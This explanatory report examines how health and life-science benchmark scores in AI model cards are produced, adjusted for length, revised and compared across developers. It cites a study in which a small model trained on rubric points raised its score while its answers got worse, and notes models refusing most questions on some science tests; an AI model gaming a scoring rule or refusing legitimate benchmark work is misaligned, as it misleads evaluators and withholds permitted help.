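# Health benchmarks in frontier model cards: how to tell whether a reported gain is real and whether the model judge can be trusted

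## How a health benchmark score is produced

A health benchmark is a fixed set of medical questions or conversations that researchers use to measure how well an AI model answers. The models in this report are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card (some companies say "model card"), which reports its tests of the model and its assessment of the model's safety. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes the card for its GPT-5.6 models as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce their safety risks before release. Health belongs in such a document because people often use chatbots for it. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 listed health among ChatGPT's three most common uses, with writing and coding.

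OpenAI's recent model cards report two health tests, HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. In both, a second language model marks the tested model's answers. OpenAI built both tests and scores its own models on them, which The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* called an obvious methodological wrinkle. The company has published the conversations and the marking method, so outsiders can rerun the tests, and several have.

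### From exam questions to conversations

Earlier medical scores came mostly from exams. MedQA, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The model picks a letter and a script compares it with the answer key, so marking takes no judgment.

Models now answer nearly every question on medical knowledge tests correctly. Ethan Goh of Stanford called such exams saturated in May 2025 (*OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Fierce Healthcare). In September 2026, Darwin, a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence, got the first perfect score on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*), so no later model can show a gain on that test. Other knowledge tests are nearing their maximum scores. The InclusionMed Collaboration ran eight current models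 through eight shortlisted health benchmarks and dropped three knowledge tests because the top three models all scored 85 or more (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

It is also unclear what the exams measured. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, but a worried person typing into a chat window supplies neither, and a good reply may begin by asking for what is missing. The review *A roadmap for medical large language models* warns that high marks on licensing-style questions may overestimate clinical reasoning in practice. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, likewise describe models that do well on specialty board questions and worse on complex medical reasoning.

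Scores differ more between models on open-ended conversations than on exam questions. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* summarises a study that compared three general-purpose models with two specialised clinical tools. The five products scored between 88.4% and 97.4% on licensing-exam questions and between 61.3% and 88.0% on open-ended medical conversations. Spichak reported for the medical publisher JMIR that the study is contested, so its ranking of the products warrants caution. A wide spread is also useful only if it comes from the answers and not from the marking, and a conversation is much harder to mark than a multiple-choice answer.

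### HealthBench and its variants

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare, it contains 5,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, some synthetic and some from people who were trying to get models to make mistakes. The users include laypeople and health workers, writing in 49 languages. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and they wrote the rubrics. A rubric is a set of criteria for marking one answer. Each criterion is worth positive or negative points, and the answer either meets it or does not. HealthBench has 48,562 distinct criteria, or roughly ten for each conversation.

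The conversations fall into seven themes. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a UK government reimplementation of the test, gives the number in each. Global health (adapting advice to local diseases and resources) is the largest with 1,097 conversations, followed by responding under uncertainty with 1,071. Emergency referrals account for only 482. Each criterion is also labelled by the quality it tests: 39% test completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication and 4% following instructions. Completeness criteria, the most common type, check whether an answer includes certain information, which is one reason developers now adjust scores for answer length.

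Two subsets have their own scores. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations that models tend to answer badly. HealthBench Consensus contains 3,671 conversations, and its score covers only how responses do on 34 behaviours that physicians strongly agreed were important.

HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026 and covers clinicians' own work: consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe how OpenAI selected 525 of 15,079 conversations with clinicians, deliberately favouring difficult ones. The model writes the next reply in each conversation. The newer test still separates strong models, which is now difficult with the original HealthBench. The scores of *InclusionMed*'s eight models on the original had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points, although the models ranged from flagship systems to small, cheap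 ones. The collaboration left HealthBench out of its index and kept HealthBench Professional.

The name "HealthBench" alone therefore says little about a score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on all four versions for the same model:

| Test | Conversations | What it marks | GPT-6 Astra, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 | Full rubrics, lay and professional users | 58.3 |
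| HealthBench Hard | 1,000 | Full rubrics, difficult conversations | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 3,671 | Only the 34 agreed behaviours | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 525 | Full rubrics, clinicians' tasks | 64.7 |

### Following one answer to a score

A script sends the model a conversation that ends with a user's message, and the model writes a reply. A language model called the model judge, or grader, then reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and returns "met" or "not met". The Inspect Evals version checks each criterion separately, so one conversation may need ten to twenty calls to the judge. A full run of HealthBench needs around fifty thousand verdicts, far more than a panel of physicians could deliver for every new release. OpenAI chose GPT-4.1 as the judge after comparing its verdicts with physicians', according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models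 outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. For HealthBench Professional, the judge is GPT-5.4.

The rest is arithmetic. Take an invented case. A man of 58 writes that his chest has felt tight for an hour and asks whether an antacid would help. The rubric has four criteria:

- tells him to call emergency services now (+8);
- names warning signs such as sweating, breathlessness or pain in the arm (+5);
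- explains in plain words that heartburn and a heart attack can feel alike (+4);
- gives a dose of aspirin without asking about allergies or blood thinners (−6).

Suppose the reply tells him to call, explains the resemblance and recommends a dose of aspirin without asking anything. It meets the first, third and last criteria. The last criterion is negative, meaning it describes a fault, so meeting it subtracts 6 points. The reply earns 8 + 4 − 6 = 6 points. The maximum is the sum of the positive criteria, 8 + 5 + 4 = 17, so the case score is 6/17, or 35%.

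*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the same rule in general form. For conversation $i$, let $w_{ij}$ be the points for criterion $j$, anywhere from −10 to +10 except zero, and let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Then

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, z_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\, w_{ij}>0} w_{ij}}$$

The benchmark score is the mean of $s_i$ over all conversations, clipped to the range 0 to 1 and usually multiplied by 100. HealthBench Professional uses the same rule but corrects each answer's score for length before averaging.

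A case score can drop below zero. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from the Hard subset, using their own company's assistant. A clinician describes a haemophilia patient with a joint bleed that will not stop and falling blood pressure. The criteria shown award 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for specific dosing of the clotting factor. A fourth criterion deducts 10 points if the reply fails to direct the user to emergency help. The assistant mentioned fluids but never said to call anyone, so it missed the 10 points for calling for help and also lost 10 under the fourth criterion. Its score on those four criteria is −3 out of 25 points, or −12%.

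Every conversation counts equally in the mean, regardless of the length of its rubric. A criterion's points determine its weight only within its own conversation. A 5-point criterion is worth half the conversation's score if the positive points add up to 10, and a tenth if they add up to 50.

### What a score of 60 means

A score of 60 means that the average answer earned 60% of the available points, after penalties, not that 60% of the answers were correct or safe. A model could score 60 by earning 60% of the points on every conversation, or by earning full points on six in ten and none on the rest. The mean does not distinguish between these cases, though the difference would matter a good deal to a patient.

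The Decoder reports that physician-written answers scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, where the doctors had unlimited time and web access. On the original HealthBench, Inspect Evals lists a score of 13 for physicians working without AI. Doctors do not normally write long chat replies that touch on everything a rubric might list, and a large part of the scale rewards such replies, so a score of 13 does not mean that they are wrong 87% of the time.

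Points earned on one criterion can also make up for points missed on another. A second reply to the man with the tight chest could name the warning signs and explain the resemblance to heartburn, but leave out the aspirin and never tell him to call anyone. It would earn 5 + 4 = 9 of 17 points, or 53%, which is a higher score than that of the reply that sent him to hospital.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with rewards that came from adding up rubric points in this way. The model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physician-agreed criteria of the Consensus variant, which were kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. A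 model judge, not clinicians, did the grading on both sets of criteria. The experiment shows that the HealthBench score can go up while the answers get worse on the criteria physicians agreed on. Because it used a small model trained directly to collect points, it does not show that frontier models earn their scores like this.

### Where error can enter

Each step of the process can move the final number without any change in the quality of the medical advice.

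Producing a score starts with the prompts, including how much of each conversation the model sees. In HealthBench Professional, 115 of the 525 cases contain a follow-up from the user, such as a request for a table of permitted foods after a question about a diet. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who work for a company that sells a clinical AI system, found that a common test script sends the model only the last message. When they sent the whole conversation instead, without any change to their system, its score rose by 5.0 points with one judge and 6.3 with another.

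A judge can apply every criterion perfectly and still reward the wrong thing if the physicians left something out of the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested additive medical rubrics by editing answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring the change in total score. Naming an extra item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key piece of advice lowered the score by 0.9 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test didn't lower it, because no criterion penalised that. A paraphrase with the same meaning moved the score by about one point, so the effects of the deletion and the needless test were barely distinguishable from noise.

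The score also depends on the settings under which the model runs, such as how long it may reason before replying. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench results because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The software company Vellum had recorded the launch figure for HealthBench Professional as 63.4, and the corrected figure is 64.7. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.5, so the correction raised the reported gain from 2.9 points to 4.2. Failed requests can also lower a medical score, whether an unreliable connection or an overcautious safety filter causes them. *InclusionMed* retried each failed request up to ten times, then counted it as a failure.

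Scores also vary with the model used as judge. Cruz and Rey-Blanco report that their system scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as judge and 65.9 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gaps can be larger when several things change together. OpenAI's o3 model scored 60 in the published HealthBench results but 50.5 when Inspect Evals ran it on 250 of the conversations with a smaller judge model. It is impossible to tell from those two scores how much of the difference is due to the judge.

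Implementations also differ in how they average case scores. Inspect Evals and *InclusionMed* clip only the final mean, so a harmful answer with a negative score pulls the average down. Ravichandran and colleagues' pseudocode sets each negative case score to zero before averaging. For three cases that score 80%, 35% and −12%, the first method gives 34.3% and the second 38.3%. The gap should be widest on HealthBench Hard, where case scores at or below zero are common. On that subset, Ravichandran and colleagues report 68 for their own assistant and 46 for GPT-5. If their code follows their pseudocode, some of that lead comes from the clipping.

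## What developers report on health and science, and which scores can be compared

OpenAI's HealthBench results go back to 2025, so they are a good place to look for a trend. In the first results, GPT-4o scored 32.0 and the reasoning model o3 scored 59.8. GPT-4o scored 0% on the Hard subset, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence*, an interview with OpenAI's Karan Singhal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) has one table covering eight models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, and the GPT-6 Astra card continues the series.

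The table below combines these results. Each cell shows the length-adjusted score, followed by the raw score in brackets. The 2025 results for GPT-4o and o3 include only raw scores.

| Model | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | (32.0) | (0) | – |
| o3 | – | (59.8) | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 (51.0) | 57.7 (63.1) | 34.7 (41.6) | 95.6 (96.0) |
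| GPT-5.1 | 39.6 (48.0) | 50.9 (64.2) | 25.4 (41.4) | 95.0 (95.8) |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 (50.0) | 56.8 (60.7) | 34.3 (38.9) | 94.4 (94.7) |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 (51.9) | 54.0 (55.7) | 29.1 (30.3) | 96.3 (96.4) |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 (57.2) | 56.5 (58.4) | 31.5 (33.8) | 95.6 (95.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 (64.1) | 57.0 (55.6) | 33.1 (31.1) | 95.5 (95.3) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.7 (62.4) | 57.0 (58.7) | 32.7 (34.3) | 95.1 (95.2) |
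| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 (59.8) | 55.8 (55.4) | 32.0 (31.4) | 95.1 (95.1) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 (68.2) | 58.3 (56.9) | 36.6 (34.2) | 95.5 (95.4) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 60.8 (59.5) | 53.2 (47.1) | 30.1 (22.1) | 96.2 (95.8) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.8 (61.2) | 54.5 (50.0) | 31.4 (25.4) | 95.9 (95.6) |

This table can be used to argue for rapid progress, no progress or decline since GPT-5, depending on which scores are quoted. Only HealthBench Professional shows a large gain, from 46.2 for GPT-5 to 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra, and 12.9 of those 18.5 points came after GPT-5.5. The two models are almost level on the other three tests, with Astra 0.6 points ahead on HealthBench, 1.9 ahead on Hard and 0.1 behind on Consensus. Astra's raw scores are lower than GPT-5's by 6.2 points on HealthBench and 7.4 on Hard, but its answers are also about 40% shorter.

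OpenAI attributes the flat scores to HealthBench approaching a noise ceiling for frontier models, a score above which differences reflect marking errors more than differences between models. It recommends HealthBench Professional instead, and says that gains on that test have predicted gains in its other internal tests much better. The cards contain no data that would let outsiders check this claim about prediction. A noise ceiling fits the Consensus results well, since every model since GPT-5 has scored between 94.4 and 96.3. It fits the Hard results less well, since adjusted scores range from 25.4 to 36.6. The flat scores could also mean that models have stopped improving on the questions lay people ask.

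The two Sol models in the last rows belong to different tiers despite the shared name. GPT-5.6 Sol was the flagship of its family, while GPT-6 Sol, which scored 3.8 points lower on HealthBench, is a cheaper alternative to Astra. OpenAI also points out that GPT-6 Sol's answers on that test are about 45% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which puts them outside the range of lengths it had used to set the length adjustment.

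The rows are mostly comparable with each other. The figures for GPT-5.5 and the three GPT-5.6 models are identical in the June and September cards, down to the average answer length, so OpenAI evidently carried the old results over instead of running the tests again. The comparison is still sound if the set-up didn't change in between. In the same cards, OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets evolve, and that scores from outside a given table are generally not comparable with those in it. This warning appears with the safety tests, not with HealthBench, but a grader can change in a health test too. OpenAI doesn't name the judge in the health sections of these cards.

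OpenAI has also released newer versions in the series since September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers updated versions of both models from 7 October, so the name "GPT-6 Sol" now needs a date to identify the version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Both documents add a test called MentalHealthBench to the health section. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.

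### GPT-5's missing eleven points

GPT-5 scored 46 on HealthBench Hard when it came out in August 2025, which is higher than any score in the Hard column above, including Astra's. In the 2026 table, GPT-5's score is only 34.7.

Most of the difference comes from the length adjustment, which OpenAI did not apply in 2025. Because GPT-5's answers on Hard averaged 2,880 characters, the adjustment takes 6.9 points off its raw score of 41.6.

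OpenAI does not explain the remaining 4.4-point difference between two raw scores for a model with the same name. It notes that comparison values come from recent snapshots of older models and "may vary slightly" from earlier cards. The difference could come from a newer snapshot, a different effort setting or a change in the marking. But 4.4 points is more than a slight variation in these tables, since it exceeds Astra's whole lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional.

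With both scores adjusted for length, Astra is 1.9 points ahead of GPT-5 on HealthBench Hard. The 2025 figure is a raw score, so comparing it with Astra's 36.6 would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's models have lost more than 9 points on difficult health questions. The 40% that The Cognitive Revolution gives as the current level on Hard is probably a raw score too, since no adjusted score in the table comes near it. The 46.2 listed for GPT-5 in the 2026 table is for HealthBench Professional, not Hard.

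### Two models called GPT-5.6 Sol

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT. It left the previous versions running in Codex, its coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work. All of them kept their names. OpenAI tells them apart in the August card by month of release, and the new versions score lower than the ones in the June card:

| Length-adjusted score | GPT-5.6 Sol, June card | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, June card | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
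|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5 | 54.0 | 55.7 | 44.1 |
| HealthBench | 57.0 | 55.0 | 55.8 | 53.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 33.1 | 31.4 | 32.0 | 28.7 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.5 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 94.8 |

The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, may affect scores as much as differences between the models do. In the August card, OpenAI says it ran safety tests at the lowest setting, because most people use the models that way, and tests of dangerous capabilities at the highest. The health section belongs to neither group and doesn't give a setting. OpenAI compares the new models with its Instant models in that section, which suggests low effort, though this is a guess.

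OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, takes the opposite approach and reports scores that are "the maximum at any effort". It lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5. According to a footnote, this is the version of Sol in the API (the service for developers), Codex and Work, and the version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations is "slightly different". The two versions' published scores on HealthBench Professional differ by 6.5 points.

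This matters because the public asks health questions in ordinary conversation. According to The Cognitive Revolution, 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. For paying users, the relevant published score is closer to 54.0 than to 60.5, although they can raise the effort with a slider. Free users get a different default model, apparently Luna, which scored 44.1.

The size of the gain also depends on which versions are compared. In June, OpenAI reported an improvement of 8.7 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, it reported an improvement of 15.6 points, from 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant to 54.0 for the new Sol. Each comparison is legitimate because OpenAI tested both models for the same table. Scores from different tables can't be meaningfully compared. Doing so would put the August Sol only 2.2 points ahead of the full GPT-5.5, and the June Sol 22.1 points ahead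 of GPT-5.5 Instant.

In August, the new Sol's scores rose on all four HealthBench tests, but it did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant on the self-harm part of another test. In that test, OpenAI simulates long conversations with users in distress and counts how many of the model's replies comply with its policies. OpenAI reported no matching increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users, and said it would keep monitoring. The June and September cards list these simulations under "Health", but the August card lists them under "Safety", so anyone who read only the health section would have missed the decline.

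### Whose score is it? Claude and other rivals

Anthropic runs its health tests differently. For the Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 cards, it used its own Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and ran the tested models at maximum effort over five trials. The Sonnet 5 card plots these results beside a GPT-5.5 score copied from OpenAI's card.

That chart puts two different measurements on one axis. OpenAI grades HealthBench Professional with GPT-5.4 and does not state in its health sections how many trials it ran. Each company also uses a judge from the same family as the models being graded, which may raise their scores. OpenAI publishes two scores for GPT-5.5 on that test, 51.8 adjusted and 57.2 raw, so the choice of score can change a comparison by 5.4 points.

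Running every model through the same procedure is fairer. OpenAI did this for three Claude models and reported the results on the Astra launch page. It used GPT-5.4 as the judge, applied the length adjustment and did not clip negative scores. The table shows these results beside a score for Claude Fable 5 from *HealthBench Professional* on LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results.

| Model | HealthBench Professional | Who ran the test | Judge |
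|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, on LLM Stats | 66.0 | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, corrected | 64.7 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 52.1 | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI has an obvious interest in these results, but they don't look rigged. Fable 5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship until Astra, on OpenAI's own test with OpenAI's own judge. LLM Stats lists a higher score for Fable 5, 66.0, which would put it first and Astra second if it is comparable with the other scores. But LLM Stats doesn't report which judge was used or whether the score is raw or adjusted, and differences in either could easily account for the 5.1 points between the two Fable 5 scores.

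Fable 5.1 scored 58.1, which is 2.8 points below the older Fable 5. Refusals may explain part of the gap. Anthropic's safety filters blocked some of the requests to Fable 5.1, and OpenAI substituted answers from Opus 5, a weaker model on this test, so the score reflects both models. The substitution probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If Fable 5.1 had otherwise matched Fable 5, and the blocked cases were of ordinary difficulty, Opus 5 would have had to answer about 60% of the test to lower the average by 2.8 points.

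The launch page has very little on other developers. Gemini 3.8 Flash is the only Google model in the comparison, and OpenAI's note about its own reruns mentions only Claude. No model from xAI, Meta or a Chinese developer appears. A model's absence from the comparison is not evidence that it gives poor health advice.

### How the Astra scores moved

OpenAI changed its health figures for the Astra launch twice, for apparently unrelated reasons. Forlini (2026) documented the first changes for Fortune in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, by comparing archived copies of the launch page. OpenAI published the page shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, took it down, and put it back almost two hours later with different numbers. The reported HealthBench Professional scores rose from 56.6 to 58.1 for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 54.5 to 56.4 for Claude Opus 5.

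A science score changed more between the two versions of the page. Vellum copied its launch figures from the earlier version, as its 56.6 for Fable 5.1 shows. On GeneBench Pro, one of OpenAI's biology tests, Vellum recorded 37.8 for Astra and 28.7 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The later version has 37.1 and 32.3. Astra's reported gain therefore fell from 9.1 points to 4.8, mostly because GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose.

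OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said the changes were fixes to give the best estimate of each model's performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late shifts in scores are common because all of these settings are still changing in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score.

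The second change, the 22 September correction for the misconfigured runs, raised Astra's Professional score by 1.3 points. OpenAI did not identify the faulty setting or repeat the old values in the notice. The old Professional score, 63.4, is still on the launch page. The current card gives only the corrected figures for HealthBench, Hard and Consensus, so readers cannot tell from it how much the error changed those scores.

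Those 1.3 points equal nearly half of the gain over GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had announced. Neither model's medical knowledge had changed, but Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 went from 6.8 points in the first version of the page to 5.3 a few hours later, and then to 6.6 after the September correction.

Neither episode is evidence of bad faith. The launch-day changes to the health scores favoured Anthropic, and the September correction favoured OpenAI. Corrections in general still warrant caution, because a company has more motive to look for faults behind a disappointing result than a flattering one. Even honest corrections can therefore push published scores up over time.

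### The science tests

Developers now publish life-science results alongside the health scores, and OpenAI puts the two in one table on the Astra launch page. These tests measure whether a model can help a researcher, which is a different skill from advising a patient. The size of Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol depends almost entirely on which test one picks:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
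|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 22.4 | 64.6 | 42.2 |
| GeneBench Pro | 32.3 | 37.1 | 4.8 |
| MedChemBench | 47.4 | 49.3 | 1.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6 | 96.0 | 1.4 |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9 | 60.3 | 0.4 |

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it called the model the best in the world for scientists. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists two results in support. Astra gained a further 9 points on Terminal-Bench Science, which gives models scientific work to do on a computer. The previous gain on that benchmark had also been by far the largest. Astra also set a record on the Vals Science Index, in which models interpret real biological data and run experiments to work out how a simulated system behaves. These are real gains on laboratory-style computing work, but they can't be used to predict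 performance on LifeSciBench, where Astra's score had barely changed.

OpenAI's comparisons use at least three methods to deal with models that won't answer, and each gives a different score for the same behaviour. OpenAI leaves Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of GeneBench Pro, MedChemBench and LifeSciBench because, it says, they refuse most of the questions. On HealthBench Professional, as described above, it filled the gaps with another model's answers. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of office work, Claude Fable 5.2's score leaves out nine tasks that a fallback model handled.

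The MedChemBench scores reported in September and November should not be read as a trend. The test covers early drug discovery, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Leads MedChemBench With 84.5% Score* (2026) describes 99 cases drawn from 117 papers and patents. Models reconstruct molecules, use evidence, rank compounds and predict their properties. In September, OpenAI labelled the test internal and reported a score of 49.3 for GPT-6 Astra. In November, EconoTimes reported 83.3 for the same model, just behind GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol rose far less, from 47.4 to a little over 58, so the gap between it and GPT-6 Astra grew from 1.9 points to about 25. Either OpenAI changed the test or the scoring, or two tests share a name.

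Anthropic's cards report a similar range of tests, including BioMysteryBench, in which models analyse biological data, and tests of bioinformatics, protein and chemistry work. Many of these tests are unreleased, so other researchers cannot rerun them on a rival's model or check the marking.

OpenAI's cards also include life-science tests in the sections that assess danger. A high score there is a warning, because a model that can troubleshoot a virology experiment for a student can do the same for someone planning an attack. One of these tests has 350 questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Each question describes a laboratory problem and offers four to ten statements about it, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. GPT-6 Sol scored 50.6% on this test, according to the GPT-6 Astra card.

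Scores on one protein test in the same part of the card have barely changed. Models predict how well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will package their contents, and OpenAI compares each model's ranking with laboratory results. A perfect match scores 1 and an unrelated ranking scores 0. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, GPT-6 Astra 0.528 and GPT-6 Sol 0.534. On a second test, of how changes to a protein called SHP2 affect its function, Astra scored 0.40, up from Sol's 0.30.

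OpenAI runs these danger tests to find the most a model can do, so their results are hard to compare with the health scores. Two of Astra's protein and virus results come from a "helpful-only" version that OpenAI trained not to refuse and that the public cannot use. The scoring method also varies from row to row. GPT-6 Sol's 44.4% on questions about laboratory protocols comes from single attempts, while its 79.2% on a test of practical laboratory know-how comes from the consensus of 32 attempts at each question.

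There is a good argument for keeping some tests private. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then remember answers that it couldn't have worked out. Bio-Probe, a new test in the GPT-6.2 card, avoids this by using results that no model can have memorised. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description, which says that seven academics supplied 21 experimental results from 2025 and 2026 that they had not yet shared publicly. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. But 21 results make a very small test, and outsiders can't add to it or rerun it.

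In EUREKA-Bench, another of OpenAI's internal tests, models try to invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI measures how accurately each method predicts results that the model has not seen, and grades the method's novelty separately. An outsider with the data could in principle check the accuracy. The novelty grade is a judgement, so readers need to know who made it.

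Unreleased tests would be easier to trust if developers described them fully. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford complained to Forlini that OpenAI gave barely any details of its internal hallucination test in the Astra card, not even the number of items. Readers need at least that number for a private test, along with who wrote the questions, how the marking worked and what a human expert scores.

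### A checklist for comparing two scores

Two health or science scores can be compared if they match on the following points. If a developer doesn't report one of these points, it is safer to assume the scores differ on it.

- Benchmark variant. HealthBench has four. For science tests, the version number matters too: OpenAI's GeneBench Pro results come from version 13.
- Model version. Look for a date and a product as well as a name. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 in one version and 54.0 in another.
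- Effort. A best result across all effort settings will usually beat a result at the setting most people use. It also has an advantage from luck, since the developer picks the highest of several runs.
- Tools and surrounding software. Astra solved 99.9% of ARC-AGI-3, a set of reasoning puzzles, with a powerful set of tools around it, and 63% with the standard set. For health questions, check whether the model could search the web.
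- System prompt, meaning the developer's standing instructions to the model. OpenAI tests in a research environment or through its API, and warns that ChatGPT may answer slightly differently because its prompt and tools differ.
- Judge. As Cruz and Rey-Blanco found, a different judge can move a score by about three points.
- Number of trials. Anthropic ran five for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. OpenAI prints margins of error for some safety tests in the Astra card, but none for HealthBench.
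- Raw or adjusted score. GPT-6 Sol is 4.6 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional before the length adjustment and 0.3 points above it afterwards.
- Refusals and failed requests. A developer can count them as zero, leave them out or fill them in from another model.

Astra's 4.2-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional does well on the checks in this list. One company ran both models on the same test and adjusted both scores in the same way, presumably with the same judge. However, the number of trials is unknown, and Sol's result dates from June. Astra's 3.8-point lead over Claude Fable 5 is less reliable, because it depends on OpenAI's rerun of a competitor's model, and the only other published figure in the comparison above puts Fable 5 ahead. Anthropic's chart of Sonnet 5 beside GPT-5.5 fails the check on the judge, which is enough to rule out that comparison.

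## Correcting scores for answer length

Even when two scores match on every point in that checklist, one model can score higher because it writes more. A rubric lists things that a good answer might contain, and a longer answer tends to contain more of them. Under the basic scoring rule, extra text lowers the score only if it contains a fault that the physicians listed in the rubric, so a model can gain points by adding paragraphs that readers may not want.

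### When extra length helps

Sometimes the extra text is what the reader needs. In the invented case of the man with the tight chest, the first reply earned 6 of 17 points. Adding one sentence that names sweating, breathlessness and arm pain as warning signs would help him and earn another 5 points, raising the case score from 35% to 65%. Three further paragraphs on diet and antacids might earn points on a fuller rubric, but he would have to read them while possibly having a heart attack.

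Clinicians often need more text than patients do. For example, a short discharge summary is still a bad one if it leaves out a drug. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters on HealthBench Professional and 1,760 on the original HealthBench. Some of that difference is probably due to the tasks, since documents and research summaries run longer than chat replies.

Detail can also be unsafe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model's answers were longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about harm reduction (making a dangerous activity less dangerous). Anthropic noticed this in its safety tests, which are separate from the health benchmarks, where Opus 5 also seems to write very long answers.

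### OpenAI's formula

OpenAI began correcting its health scores for length in April 2026. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company accepts that a longer answer may be better if the added information is valuable. But it argues that needless length makes answers less useful to patients and clinicians, and that a developer could use long answers to push up a score without making the model any safer or more usable. The correction is

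$$\text{adjusted} = \text{raw} - r \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

where $L$ is the average length of the model's final replies in characters and $r$ is a rate in points per 500 characters. An average of 2,000 characters, roughly 330 English words, leaves the score unchanged. Longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them. Only the final reply counts, so a model can reason for as long as it likes beforehand without a penalty.

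Each of the four tests has its own rate. The last three columns follow from the formula:

| Test | Rate $r$ | Extra characters that cost one point | Effect of a 4,000-character average | Effect of a 1,000-character average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 340 | −5.9 | +2.9 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 167 | −12.0 | +6.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 128 | −15.7 | +7.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 2,500 | −0.8 | +0.4 |

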